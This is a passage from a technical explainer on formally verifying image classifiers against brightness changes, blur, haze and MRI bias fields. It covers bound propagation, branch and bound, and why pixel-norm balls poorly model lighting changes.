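# Verifying image classifiers against brightness changes, bias fields and other semantic perturbations

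## What it means to verify an image classifier

Verifying an image classifier means proving mathematically that it gives the same answer for every altered version of an image within a stated range. The alteration might be a change in lighting, camera shake, or a bias field, which is the smooth, uneven shading that a magnetic resonance scanner can add to a scan. These changes are called semantic perturbations. A known image operation produces each one, and a few numbers, such as the increase in brightness or the strength of the blur, specify it exactly.

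Research on verifying image classifiers grew out of a more artificial concern than changes in lighting. In 2013, researchers found that small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, could make a neural network misclassify a picture with high confidence. Most verification work since then has dealt with that threat, so the standard question is whether the classification can change when every pixel varies independently by a tiny amount. This is a poor description of a change in lighting, but the definitions and most of the algorithms carry over to lighting changes, and they are easiest to understand through the standard question.

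### The classifier and the claim about it

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, so a 32 by 32 colour image is a vector of 3,072 values. Verification papers mostly study classifiers that pass this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies a linear map, $z = Wx + b$, which gives every neuron a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant. It then applies an activation function to each sum, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer leaves out the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

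A network small enough to work by hand will serve for everything that follows. Its pictures have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each measured as a difference from mid-grey, so that a plain grey picture is $(0, 0)$. It has two hidden neurons,

$$z_1 = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 0.5, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + 0.5,$$

whose outputs are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. Class A gets the score $h_1 + 1.5$ and class B gets $h_2$. On the grey picture both hidden neurons output 0.5, the scores are 2 and 0.5, and the network answers A.

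The gap between the correct class's score and the best score among the other classes is the margin, here 1.5. A positive margin means a correct answer. Now take one picture $x_0$ with correct class $y$, and call the set of all its permitted altered versions the perturbation set $S(x_0)$. The classifier is locally robust at $x_0$ if the smallest margin over that set is positive:

$$\min_{x \in S(x_0)} \Big( s_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} s_j(x) \Big) > 0,$$

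where $s_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$. "Local" is a real restriction. The property concerns one picture, and a proof for one scan carries no information about the next patient's. It also depends on somebody choosing a sensible set. As Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out, a negligible range of perturbation makes the result uninformative, while a very large one admits pictures that a classifier ought to put in another class.

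The standard set of altered pictures is a pixel-norm ball, which contains every picture within a fixed distance of the original. When distance is measured by the largest change to any single pixel, the ball is a box. For the two-pixel network, a box of radius 1 lets each pixel move independently by up to 1 in either direction. A person can verify this case by hand. The two hidden outputs never differ by more than $z_1$ and $z_2$ do, and those differ by exactly $x_2$, which is at most 1 in size. The margin $1.5 + h_1 - h_2$ therefore cannot fall below 0.5, a value it reaches at $(0, -1)$, for example, so the network is robust on this set. A verifier has to reach the same conclusion mechanically, on networks where nobody can spot such a shortcut.

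### Three outcomes, and why testing is not enough

Running a verifier on one picture has three possible outcomes. It may return a certificate, a proof that the classifier's answer holds over the whole perturbation set. It may return a counterexample, a picture in that set that the classifier gets wrong. Or it may return neither because its bounds were too coarse or its time ran out, in which case the picture may still have no counterexample.

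Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network. Certificates are harder to check, so when two tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, the tool that claims a violation has to produce the offending input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), written by the organisers, lists checkable proofs that a property holds as a longer-term goal.

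Testing a classifier on many altered pictures can find a counterexample, but it cannot show that none exists, because pixel values and brightness levels vary continuously and the answer might change in a small region between two tested points. (Testing becomes a proof if one also bounds how far the margin can move between neighbouring points, but finding that bound is itself verification.) Even a guided search can miss a counterexample. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. The attack used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the picture slightly in the direction that most damages the correct answer, with 200 steps and ten random restarts. The network still classified the worst picture this search found as an "eight", but an exhaustive search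 over the same range found one that the network classified as a "two".

Sampling is more attractive when there are only a few parameters, but it is still not safe. SobolBox, a 2026 competition entrant, samples the input range, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes those verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers penalised two of its answers on a benchmark of image generators with five input parameters, in a category that covers both wrong verdicts and missing counterexamples.

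### Interval bounds

The proof methods below all compute a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the image is certified. If it is negative, the smallest margin may still be positive, but proving that requires a tighter bound.

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest way to get such a number. It carries a lower and an upper value for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Write the intervals entering a linear layer as a vector of midpoints $\mu$ and a vector of half-widths $r$. The intervals leaving it have

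$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so one applies it to the two ends of each interval and moves on. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the two-pixel network, each input has midpoint 0 and half-width 1. Both hidden sums have midpoint 0.5 and half-width $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, so each lies between −1 and 2, and after the ReLU each output lies between 0 and 2. The margin $1.5 + h_1 - h_2$ is then at least $1.5 + 0 - 2 = -0.5$. Because this bound is negative, it gives no certificate, although the true minimum is +0.5.

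The bound is loose because it pairs $h_1 = 0$ with $h_2 = 2$, and no picture produces both values. The only picture where $h_2$ reaches 2 is $(1, -1)$, where $h_1$ is 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same pixels, and in a deep network the resulting error compounds with every layer. Gowal and colleagues tighten the bounds a little by merging the last linear layer with the margin before bounding it, which helps whenever one hidden neuron feeds several scores. More importantly, they found that a network can be trained to keep these crude bounds tight. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the bounds are often too weak to prove anything.

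### Straight lines around a ReLU

Symbolic bound propagation keeps some of the information about how neurons depend on the inputs that interval propagation discards. For each neuron, it stores a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value, both written as linear expressions in the inputs. Linear layers are easy to handle because a weighted sum of linear expressions is also linear. A ReLU whose input is always positive leaves the expressions unchanged, and one whose input is always negative outputs zero. Only ReLUs whose input can take either sign are difficult to handle.

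Take the hidden neurons above, with inputs between −1 and 2. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from −1 to 0 and then climbs to the point (2, 2). No single straight line matches it, so the verifier encloses it between two. The tightest line above the graph joins its endpoints:

$$h \le \tfrac{2}{3}(z + 1).$$

Any lower bound $h \ge \alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid. The upper and lower lines together form the linear relaxation of the ReLU. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at $z = 0$, where it allows an output of 2/3 but the true output is 0. A common rule sets the lower line's slope to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Here those areas are 3 and 1.5, so the slope is 1. CROWN, the method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), chooses each neuron's lines in this adaptive way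 and also handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan activations. Symbolic interval propagation and DeepPoly are closely related techniques.

To bound the margin from below, the verifier replaces $h_1$, which helps the margin, by its lower line, and $h_2$, which hurts it, by its upper line:

$$1.5 + h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 1.5 + \alpha z_1 - \tfrac{2}{3}(z_2 + 1).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side is $1 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{5}{6}x_2$. Its minimum over the box is −1/6, at $(-1, -1)$. This is much better than −0.5 but still negative, so it does not certify the image. With $\alpha = 2/3$, the $x_1$ terms cancel and the expression becomes $\tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2$. Its minimum is +1/6, so the image is certified.

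So the line with the larger area was the one that proved the property. The best slope depends on the property being verified, and a later version of the method, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. On a large network even the best slopes may leave the bound below zero, because the relaxation errors of many neurons add up.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. The bounds tighten because the neurons' values vary over smaller ranges within each part. If every part has a positive bound, the whole set is certified. If a part still fails, the verifier can divide it again. Verifiers use two kinds of division.

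Input splitting cuts the perturbation set itself. Suppose the verifier in the example can only use slope 1, which gives a bound of −1/6, and it cuts the box at $x_1 = 0$. In the half where $x_1$ is positive, both hidden sums lie between 0 and 2, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the margin is exactly $1.5 + x_2$, which is at least 0.5. In the other half, both sums lie between −1 and 1, so both outputs lie between 0 and 1, and plain interval bounds give a margin of at least $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. One cut is therefore enough to prove that the margin is positive and to find its exact minimum, 0.5.

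Neuron splitting divides the problem by whether a chosen ReLU is active (its input is positive) or inactive, rather than by input values. Suppose we split on the second hidden neuron. If it is active, then $h_2 = z_2$ with no relaxation error, and since $h_1 \ge z_1$, the margin is at least $1.5 + z_1 - z_2 = 1.5 + x_2$, which is again at least 0.5. If it is inactive, then $h_2 = 0$ and the margin is at least 1.5.

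Once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is linear, and linear programming can decide each case exactly. The process therefore always finishes in principle, but $n$ undecided ReLUs can mean $2^n$ cases. A worked example by Meng and colleagues has four ReLUs and sixteen cases, whereas the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on small colour photographs has about 230,000 hidden units. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

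*Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) notes that input splitting is particularly effective when the input has few dimensions, while neuron splitting suits perturbations with many dimensions. A semantic perturbation has few dimensions when the verifier treats its parameters as the input.

Results from the 2026 competition give a rough measure of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, uses the same bound propagation library as the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, but never splits. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, SuperSimple proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139 that hold.

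### Sound, complete, and certified accuracy

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a picture that has a counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite verdict. Interval and symbolic bounds used alone are sound but incomplete, because they leave some safe pictures undecided. Branch and bound can make them complete for ReLU networks, as can encoding the network exactly for a mixed-integer solver, using a variable that is either 0 or 1 to represent each ReLU's state. Even a complete verifier can leave pictures undecided if it has a time limit, such as ten minutes.

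A verifier's theoretical soundness also assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks run on rounded floating-point numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order of its operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. The networks were deliberately adversarial, and there is no reason to expect a hospital's classifier to behave like them. Software bugs are perhaps a more common risk.

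Papers usually report a classifier's certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds a certificate. Timeouts count against the classifier, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on its true accuracy under the perturbation, and it depends on the verifier as well as the network. Ladner and colleagues show how much the verifier can matter, using two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, and the verifier had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

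| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The table shows that the wider network is harder to verify, but not which network is more robust. The wider one has clearly lower certified accuracy, though if every timeout were a robust image, it would reach 74.61%, against 72.62% for the narrower one.

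### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won the competition in both years, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT in 2026. The best tools now run linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, some of which perturb only a single pixel, yet it solved just 38 of 60 robustness problems on much smaller networks that a benchmark designer had picked to span easy and hard cases.

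## Why a pixel-norm ball is the wrong set for a change of light

Existing verification tools already accept pixel-norm balls, in which every pixel varies independently. A ball with a large enough radius contains any change of light, but it also contains many images that no change of light would produce.

### A line inside a box

Scale the pixel values so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A brightness shift adds the same amount $\beta$ to every value, and any value that would pass 0 or 1 stops there, which is called clipping. If $\beta$ can lie anywhere between $-b$ and $b$, the perturbation set is

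$$S_{\text{bright}}(x_0) = \{\, \mathrm{clip}(x_0 + \beta \mathbf{1}) : -b \le \beta \le b \,\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. No pixel moves by more than $b$, so every picture in this set also belongs to the maximum-norm ball of radius $b$. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, call the brightness set "clearly a subset" of the ball. Clipping aside, the ball is a box and the brightness shifts are one of its diagonals.

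If the ball contains every image the brightness shift can produce, a certificate for the ball also covers the shift, and any shifted image that fools the classifier is a counterexample on the ball. But a counterexample on the ball may be an image that no change of light could produce, so it doesn't show that a brightness shift can fool the classifier.

The two-pixel network from the previous section shows how far apart the two answers can be. On a box of radius $r$ its smallest margin is $1.5 - r$, so it is robust at radius 1 but not at radius 2. The picture $(2, -2)$, for example, gives $h_1 = 1.5$ and $h_2 = 3.5$, and class B wins by 0.5. A brightness shift can't reach that picture because it moves both pixels together. With $x_1 = x_2 = \beta$, the hidden sums become

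$$z_1 = 1.5\beta + 0.5, \qquad z_2 = 0.5\beta + 0.5,$$

and the margin never falls below $7/6$, its value at $\beta = -1/3$, where the first neuron switches off. This network withstands brightness shifts of any size, yet a verifier that reports a failure on the ball of radius 2 is correct.

### What else is in the ball

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for large classifiers, has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. The ball lets all of them vary independently, whereas a brightness shift has one free number. A shift of 0.1, about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, has size 0.1 in the maximum norm. In the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, its size is $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 38.8$.

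A brightness shift that causes no clipping preserves every difference between pixels, and those differences make up the edges and textures. A perturbation within the maximum-norm ball of radius 0.1 can darken one pixel and lighten another, changing their difference by up to 0.2. It can therefore erase any detail that stands out from its surroundings by less than 0.2. If a shadow on a chest X-ray is that faint, the ball contains a version of the scan without it, and a classifier that gave both the same diagnosis would be making a mistake. At radius 0.5, every ball contains the same flat grey picture, so two images with different correct labels can't both have certificates, whatever the classifier.

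A Euclidean ball of radius 38.8 allows a different kind of damage. About 1,505 values can go from black to white while the others stay unchanged, which is enough to paint over a patch of 22 by 22 pixels that could hold an entire distant traffic sign. The Euclidean size of a shift also depends on resolution, so the same 0.1 shift measures only 5.5 on a 32 by 32 colour image.

A person could still recognise a high-contrast subject in a photograph with noise of 0.1, but certification fails for many images at much smaller radii. The CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section had certified accuracies of 60% and 66% at a radius of 2/255, and a ball that contains a 0.1 shift needs a radius almost 13 times as large.

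A small ball may be certifiable but leaves out ordinary changes of light. A ball large enough to include them usually can't be certified for present classifiers, though this is an empirical claim and doesn't follow from the geometry alone.

### How large the gap is in practice

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, measured both kinds of robustness on the same pictures. Their haze perturbation blends an image with a uniform colour $C$,

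$$x' = (1 - \epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C,$$

so that $\epsilon = 0$ leaves the picture alone and $\epsilon = 1$ replaces it with solid fog. They extended Marabou, a verifier that turns the network and the question into constraints for a solver, to handle this formula. For two small speed-sign classifiers, 1A and 1B, they then looked for the smallest haze level and the smallest pixel-norm radius that changed the answer. Four of the images they list are enough to show the pattern.

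| Image | 1A, pixel radius | 1A, haze | 1B, pixel radius | 1B, haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.623 | 0.006 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.830 | 0.010 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.006 | 0.752 |

The haze level $\epsilon$ and the pixel radius aren't directly comparable, since haze moves a pixel by $\epsilon$ times its distance from the fog colour. Still, white fog at level 0.6 moves a black pixel by 0.6, and these networks fail on balls of radius 0.01 or less. The pixel radius is also a poor guide for choosing a network. On images 4 and 52, network 1B tolerates more pixel noise than 1A but less haze. On image 114, both networks have the same pixel radius, but 1A tolerates twice as much haze.

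Blur gives a clearer test, because Brückner and Lomuscio ran the same verifier on both descriptions of it. The older description gives each pixel a range, from the darkest to the lightest value in its neighbourhood, and so encloses every possible blur in a box. Even with neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels, the verifier certified none of 197 problems across four benchmarks. For 196 of them it found counterexamples, which are images inside the box that the networks misclassify, so a better verifier could not have certified those problems either.

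They then described particular blurs by a single number, their strength. For 3 by 3 blurs at up to full strength, the same verifier certified 42 to 44 of 45 problems on handwritten-digit networks. On ResNet18, which has 11.7 million parameters, it certified 32 to 42 of 50, depending on the type and direction of the blur. The remaining problems all had counterexamples, which were actual blurred pictures that an engineer could look at. A guarantee over the box would be stronger, since the box covers every blur of that size, but it is of little use if it fails on every image.

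Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) report a gap of two to three orders of magnitude between the colour and lighting changes they could certify through pixel ranges and those they could certify through the parameters themselves (*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*).

### Operation, parameters and ranges

A threat model specifies which alterations a classifier has to withstand. The term comes from computer security, where an adversary makes the alterations, but it applies equally well when the weather or a scanner makes them. For images, a threat model needs an operation $g$, the parameters $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k)$ that control it, and a permitted range $I_i$ for each parameter. Together they define the perturbation set:

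$$S(x_0) = \{\, g(x_0, \theta) : \theta_i \in I_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k \,\}.$$

Mohapatra and colleagues use this form and measure a perturbation in $\theta$ rather than in the pixels, so a rotation is measured in degrees. They also point out that the pixel-norm ball is a special case, with one additive parameter for every pixel value. A verifier built for pixel-norm balls can therefore, in principle, search over $\theta$ instead.

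A robustness claim has to specify the parameter ranges as well as the operation. "Robust to brightness" has no definite meaning without a bound on $\beta$, such as 0.02 or 0.2. The choice of operation should also reflect the changes that occur where the classifier is used. In medical imaging, for instance, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) list scanner hardware upgrades and changes in image acquisition among the causes of performance drift after deployment.

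The ball is unusual in how many parameters it has. The count in the last row of the table is for a 224 by 224 colour image, and the other counts don't depend on image size.

| Perturbation | What the operation does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | adds one amount to every value | 1 |
| Brightness and contrast | scales every value, then adds one amount | 2 |
| Hue | turns every colour around the colour wheel | 1 |
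| Third-order bias field | scales and shifts values smoothly across the image | 32 |
| Rotation | turns the image about its centre | 1 |
| Motion blur in a fixed direction | averages each pixel with neighbours along a line | 1 |
| Square occlusion | covers a patch of given position and size | 3 |
| Pixel-norm ball | adds a separate amount to every value | 150,528 |

Henriksen and Lomuscio model the bias field with two polynomials in pixel position, one that multiplies the pixel intensities and one that is added to them. Each polynomial has 16 coefficients, so the bias field has 32 parameters.

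When a parameter takes only whole-number values, testing every value can prove that a classifier is robust. For example, an image has 441 possible shifts of up to ten whole pixels horizontally and vertically, and running the classifier on all of them shows whether any shift changes its prediction. Mohapatra and colleagues handle translation and occlusion this way, though the number of cases multiplies when several such changes are combined. Brightness and rotation angle vary continuously, so their values can't all be tested.

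Researchers keep returning to balls because the usual input format for verifiers gives each input its own lower and upper limit, which can't express that all the pixels move together. In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and colleagues found that existing tools could not directly take any of their 5,508 problems with coordinated changes to images, sound recordings or health-monitoring signals. After they rewrote the problems in terms of a single strength parameter, the tools solved 4,289 within 60 seconds each.

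### Photometric, geometric, convolutional and learned changes

Photometric perturbations change pixel values without moving anything in the image. They include changes to brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, as well as bias fields. Each pixel's new value depends only on its old colour, the perturbation's parameters and, for a bias field, the pixel's position.

Geometric perturbations, such as rotation, scaling and shearing, move the scene across the pixel grid. A ball suits them even worse than it suits lighting changes. If a sharp black-and-white edge moves by one pixel, the pixels along it change by 1, so a ball that includes the shifted image must have radius 1 and therefore contains every image. Geometric perturbations are also harder to encode, because a rotated point usually lands between pixels and the software has to interpolate its value from several pixels.

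In a convolutional perturbation, each new pixel is a weighted sum of the old pixel and its neighbours, with the weights set by a table called a kernel. Averaging the neighbours blurs the picture, placing the weights along a line imitates camera shake, and surrounding a large central weight with negative ones sharpens the picture. Brückner and Lomuscio vary the strength by moving gradually from a kernel that changes nothing to one that applies the full blur, so every new pixel value is a linear function of one number, the strength.

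Learned perturbations have no explicit formula. A generative model trained on examples produces the altered images, and its latent variables are the perturbation's parameters. The images in the set therefore depend on how well the model learned.

The boundaries aren't strict. Haze is photometric when the fog is uniform, but real fog thickens with distance, so its effect depends on the geometry of the scene. Duong and colleagues divide changes differently, into those that apply the same rule everywhere, such as a filter, and those whose rule varies with position, such as the uneven stretching of a recording. A bias field doesn't quite fit their second class, because their definition requires the weights for each output to sum to 1, and the weights don't sum to 1 in a corner that the field brightens.

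### The case for balls

The main advantage of a ball is that it covers small changes whatever their cause. A certificate at radius 2/255 covers any combination of sensor noise, compression artefacts, deliberate attacks and unforeseen faults, as long as no pixel changes by more than two steps out of 255. Balls are the natural choice against an adversary who can edit pixels at will. Paterson and colleagues also consider them meaningful when each input is a physical quantity, such as the speeds and courses given to an aircraft collision-avoidance network.

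Independent pixel noise is a realistic concern in medicine too. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial on verifying medical classifiers, lists scanner noise, bias fields and contrast changes as perturbations a model has to withstand.

Semantic threat models, by contrast, can be very narrow. A certificate for camera shake at 45 degrees doesn't cover shake at 50 degrees, and Brückner and Lomuscio acknowledge that their method needs a separate run for each kernel. Similarly, a certificate for brightness shifts of up to 0.1 doesn't strictly cover a brighter picture with a trace of sensor noise, though one can add the noise to the threat model:

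$$x' = x_0 + \beta \mathbf{1} + \delta, \qquad |\beta| \le 0.1, \quad |\delta_i| \le 0.002.$$

Allowing a small change to each pixel on top of a brightness shift gives a set shaped like a thin tube around the line of brightness shifts. The tube includes some of the per-pixel variation that the ball allows, but it also brings back one parameter per pixel, which makes splitting the input far less effective.

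These are good reasons to certify a small ball as well, but it can't replace a lighting certificate. The ball covers unforeseen causes only if they change pixel values by at most two steps out of 255, and a cloud passing over the sun can easily change them by more.

### A study that seems to show the reverse

*Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations* (DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, an undated manuscript on an author's web page) reports more counterexamples for brightness than for noise. But if brightness shifts are a subset of pixel noise, they can't be more dangerous than noise of the same size.

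The experiments used two MedMNIST datasets of 28-by-28-pixel medical images, one of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia and one of skin lesions in seven classes. A small fully connected network and a small convolutional one were trained on each dataset. The verifiers Marabou and α,β-CROWN were run on 20 correctly classified images per setting, for 640 runs in all. Brightness shifts led to 106 counterexamples in 320 runs, and pixel noise to 39 in 320. The contrast was greatest for the convolutional network on X-rays, where brightness shifts led to 23 counterexamples and pixel noise to 1.

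The radii explain how this is possible. Brightness could shift by up to 5 or 10 steps out of 255, while the noise had a radius of 1 or 3 steps on the X-rays and 3 or 5 on the skin images. Most of the comparison therefore sets a larger brightness shift against smaller noise. The only radius that the two share is 5 steps, on the skin images, with 40 runs in each row:

| Network | Perturbation set | Robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
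|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | ball | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Fully connected | brightness | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Convolutional | ball | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| Convolutional | brightness | 8 | 21 | 11 |

The convolutional rows are compatible with containment. If the images were the same, every brightness counterexample was also in the ball, and the verifiers failed to find some of them in the 22 undecided runs. The fully connected rows are not compatible, since no runs were undecided and there are 7 counterexamples for brightness but only 6 for the ball. The 7 is also inconsistent with the report that both verifiers decided the same 20 images and never disagreed, which would make the total even. Perhaps the images differed between runs, or clipping was applied to one set and not the other. A discrepancy of one run hardly matters by itself, but the overall totals don't match either. The text gives 145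 counterexamples, while the comparison of the two verifiers adds up to 160.

A more serious uncertainty is which problem the verifiers were given. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam define brightness correctly, with one $\beta$ shared by all pixels. They say that standard tools assume independent input ranges, which makes the sharing "nontrivial to enforce in practice", but they don't explain how they enforced it. If they gave each pixel its own range, their brightness runs tested pixel-norm balls of radius 5 and 10, and the larger radius alone would account for the extra counterexamples.

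Some of the results suggest that both sets were the same ball. The fully connected network did almost equally well on a line and on a box with hundreds of dimensions. The undecided brightness runs are also surprising for a one-parameter problem on such small networks. Brückner and Lomuscio had no timeouts on their one-parameter blurs, even with ResNet18, although they allowed 1,800 seconds per problem and Marabou had 120 here. But the convolutional rows differ more than one would expect if the sets had been the same, and the manuscript doesn't settle the question.

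If the encoding was right, the convolutional X-ray network was robust in 38 of 40 runs at a noise radius of 3 steps, but in only 6 of 40 when brightness could shift by up to 10 steps, about 4% of the full range. That would be a good example of a plausible change of light that falls outside a small ball, though 20 images per setting are too few for strong statistical claims, according to the paper. If the encoding was wrong, the figures show only that the network was robust less often to noise of radius 10 than to noise of radius 3.

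## Bias fields: where they come from and how they are defined

A bias field multiplies each pixel by a factor, called the gain, that varies smoothly across the image. For example, the left side might be 5% too bright and the right side 5% too dark. This can happen when a room has a window on one side, or when a scanner records one half of the brain more strongly than the other. A uniform brightness shift describes a longer exposure well enough, but not these uneven changes.

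### Where the shading comes from

An MRI scanner sends radio-frequency pulses into the body and records the faint radio signal that returns. With a perfect scanner, the same tissue would have the same brightness wherever it lay. But the transmitted field is stronger in some places than in others, so it excites some tissue more. The receiving coils add a second distortion because they pick up nearby tissue better than distant tissue, which makes the nearby tissue look brighter. Both effects change gradually with position, so the shading has no edges. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) reports that this non-uniformity is commonly 10–20% across the image.

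Stronger magnets make bias fields worse because they need a higher radio frequency, which shortens the wavelength. At 7 tesla (most hospital scanners run at 1.5 or 3), the wavelength inside tissue is shorter than the body is wide, so the waves interfere and leave bright and dark patches. *Deep learning based correction of RF field induced inhomogeneities*, a study of prostate images at 7 tesla, describes uneven contrast as well as uneven brightness. A smooth gain can't fully reproduce uneven contrast, because it multiplies neighbouring tissues by nearly the same factor, leaving the ratio between them almost unchanged.

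*Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2020) attributes bias fields in X-ray images to radiation that varies in strength across the picture. It counts vignetting and changes in illumination as the equivalents in ordinary photographs. Almost every lens produces vignetting, a darkening towards the corners, while a lamp to one side produces a gradient from left to right. These effects have different physical causes, but a smoothly varying gain is a reasonable first description of all of them.

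### Correction, and why some shading remains

The usual model of a shaded scan, which Zhu, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *VHU-Net*, also adopt, is

$$r = b \odot f + n,$$

where $r$ is the recorded image, $b$ the bias field, $f$ the image without shading, $n$ noise, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Correction means recovering $f$ from $r$ alone. Leaving noise aside, this has no unique answer. For any smooth positive function $s$, the field $b \odot s$ and the image $f / s$ have the same product as $b$ and $f$, so the scan can't show whether a gradual darkening comes from the scanner or from the patient. Every correction method needs some further assumption to decide.

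N4, the best-known correction program, assumes that each tissue has a roughly uniform brightness. It takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Shading spreads each tissue over a range of brightness levels, which blurs the histogram. N4 estimates a sharper histogram, works out how much each pixel would have to change to match it, and keeps only the smooth part of that change by fitting B-splines (smooth surfaces pieced together from low-degree polynomials). It then removes this estimate of the field and repeats the process with progressively finer splines.

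N4 works well on brains. Zhu and colleagues explain that it is slow and works less well on the abdomen and prostate, where the tissues themselves vary a lot in intensity. The prostate study found that at 7 tesla the field varies too quickly for N4, which assumes a smooth field.

Neural networks can correct a scan faster, but training one normally requires clean reference scans, which are extremely scarce. The prostate study made its own by combining 1.5-tesla images with simulated 7-tesla radio fields. *MRI bias field correction with an implicitly trained CNN* (2022) describes a network that trains without reference scans and, according to Zhu and colleagues, beats N4 on both speed and quality. Many other methods use N4's output as the clean reference, so their networks may learn N4's mistakes.

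Trained correctors also depend on the source of their training data. *Zero-shot Bias Correction* (2025) notes that simulated training fields have to suit the device and the anatomy, and that performance drops on scans from a different source. It proposes a small network that needs no training data. None of these methods removes the underlying ambiguity, so a classifier in a hospital will still receive some scans with leftover shading. The amount of leftover shading is hard to measure because doing so would require the true field.

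### The polynomial definition

The formula that verifiers use comes from Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, and Henriksen and Lomuscio restate it in full. For a single row of $n$ pixels, a bias field of order $k$ is a polynomial in pixel position:

$$B_i(a) = \sum_{t=0}^{k} a_t \left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^t.$$

Here $i$ is the pixel's number, and dividing by $n$ scales the positions so that the last one is 1. The coefficients $a_0, \dots, a_k$ fix one particular field. The altered image uses two such fields, one that multiplies and one that adds:

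$$x'_i = x_i\, B_i(a^{m}) + B_i(a^{a}).$$

Suppose four pixels at positions 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have values $(0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8)$. If the multiplicative field has order one, with coefficients 1.05 and −0.05, and the additive field is zero, the gain at position $u$ is $1.05 - 0.05u$.

| Position | Original value | Gain | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.0375 | 0.2075 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.025 | 0.41 |
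| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.0125 | 0.6075 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The first pixel has the largest gain, but the second changes most, by 0.01, because a multiplicative change is proportional to the pixel's own value. A black pixel doesn't change, so the dark background of a brain scan stays dark. This is more realistic than a brightness shift that turns the air around the head grey.

At order zero, each polynomial is a constant and the formula becomes $x'_i = a^m_0 x_i + a^a_0$. Setting $a^m_0 = 1$ gives a uniform brightness shift, and setting $a^a_0 = 0$ gives a uniform contrast change. Some software changes contrast around mid-grey instead of black, using $0.5 + c\,(x_i - 0.5)$, which is also of order zero, with $a^m_0 = c$ and $a^a_0 = 0.5\,(1 - c)$.

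For an image with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, the terms are products of a power of the row position and a power of the column position:

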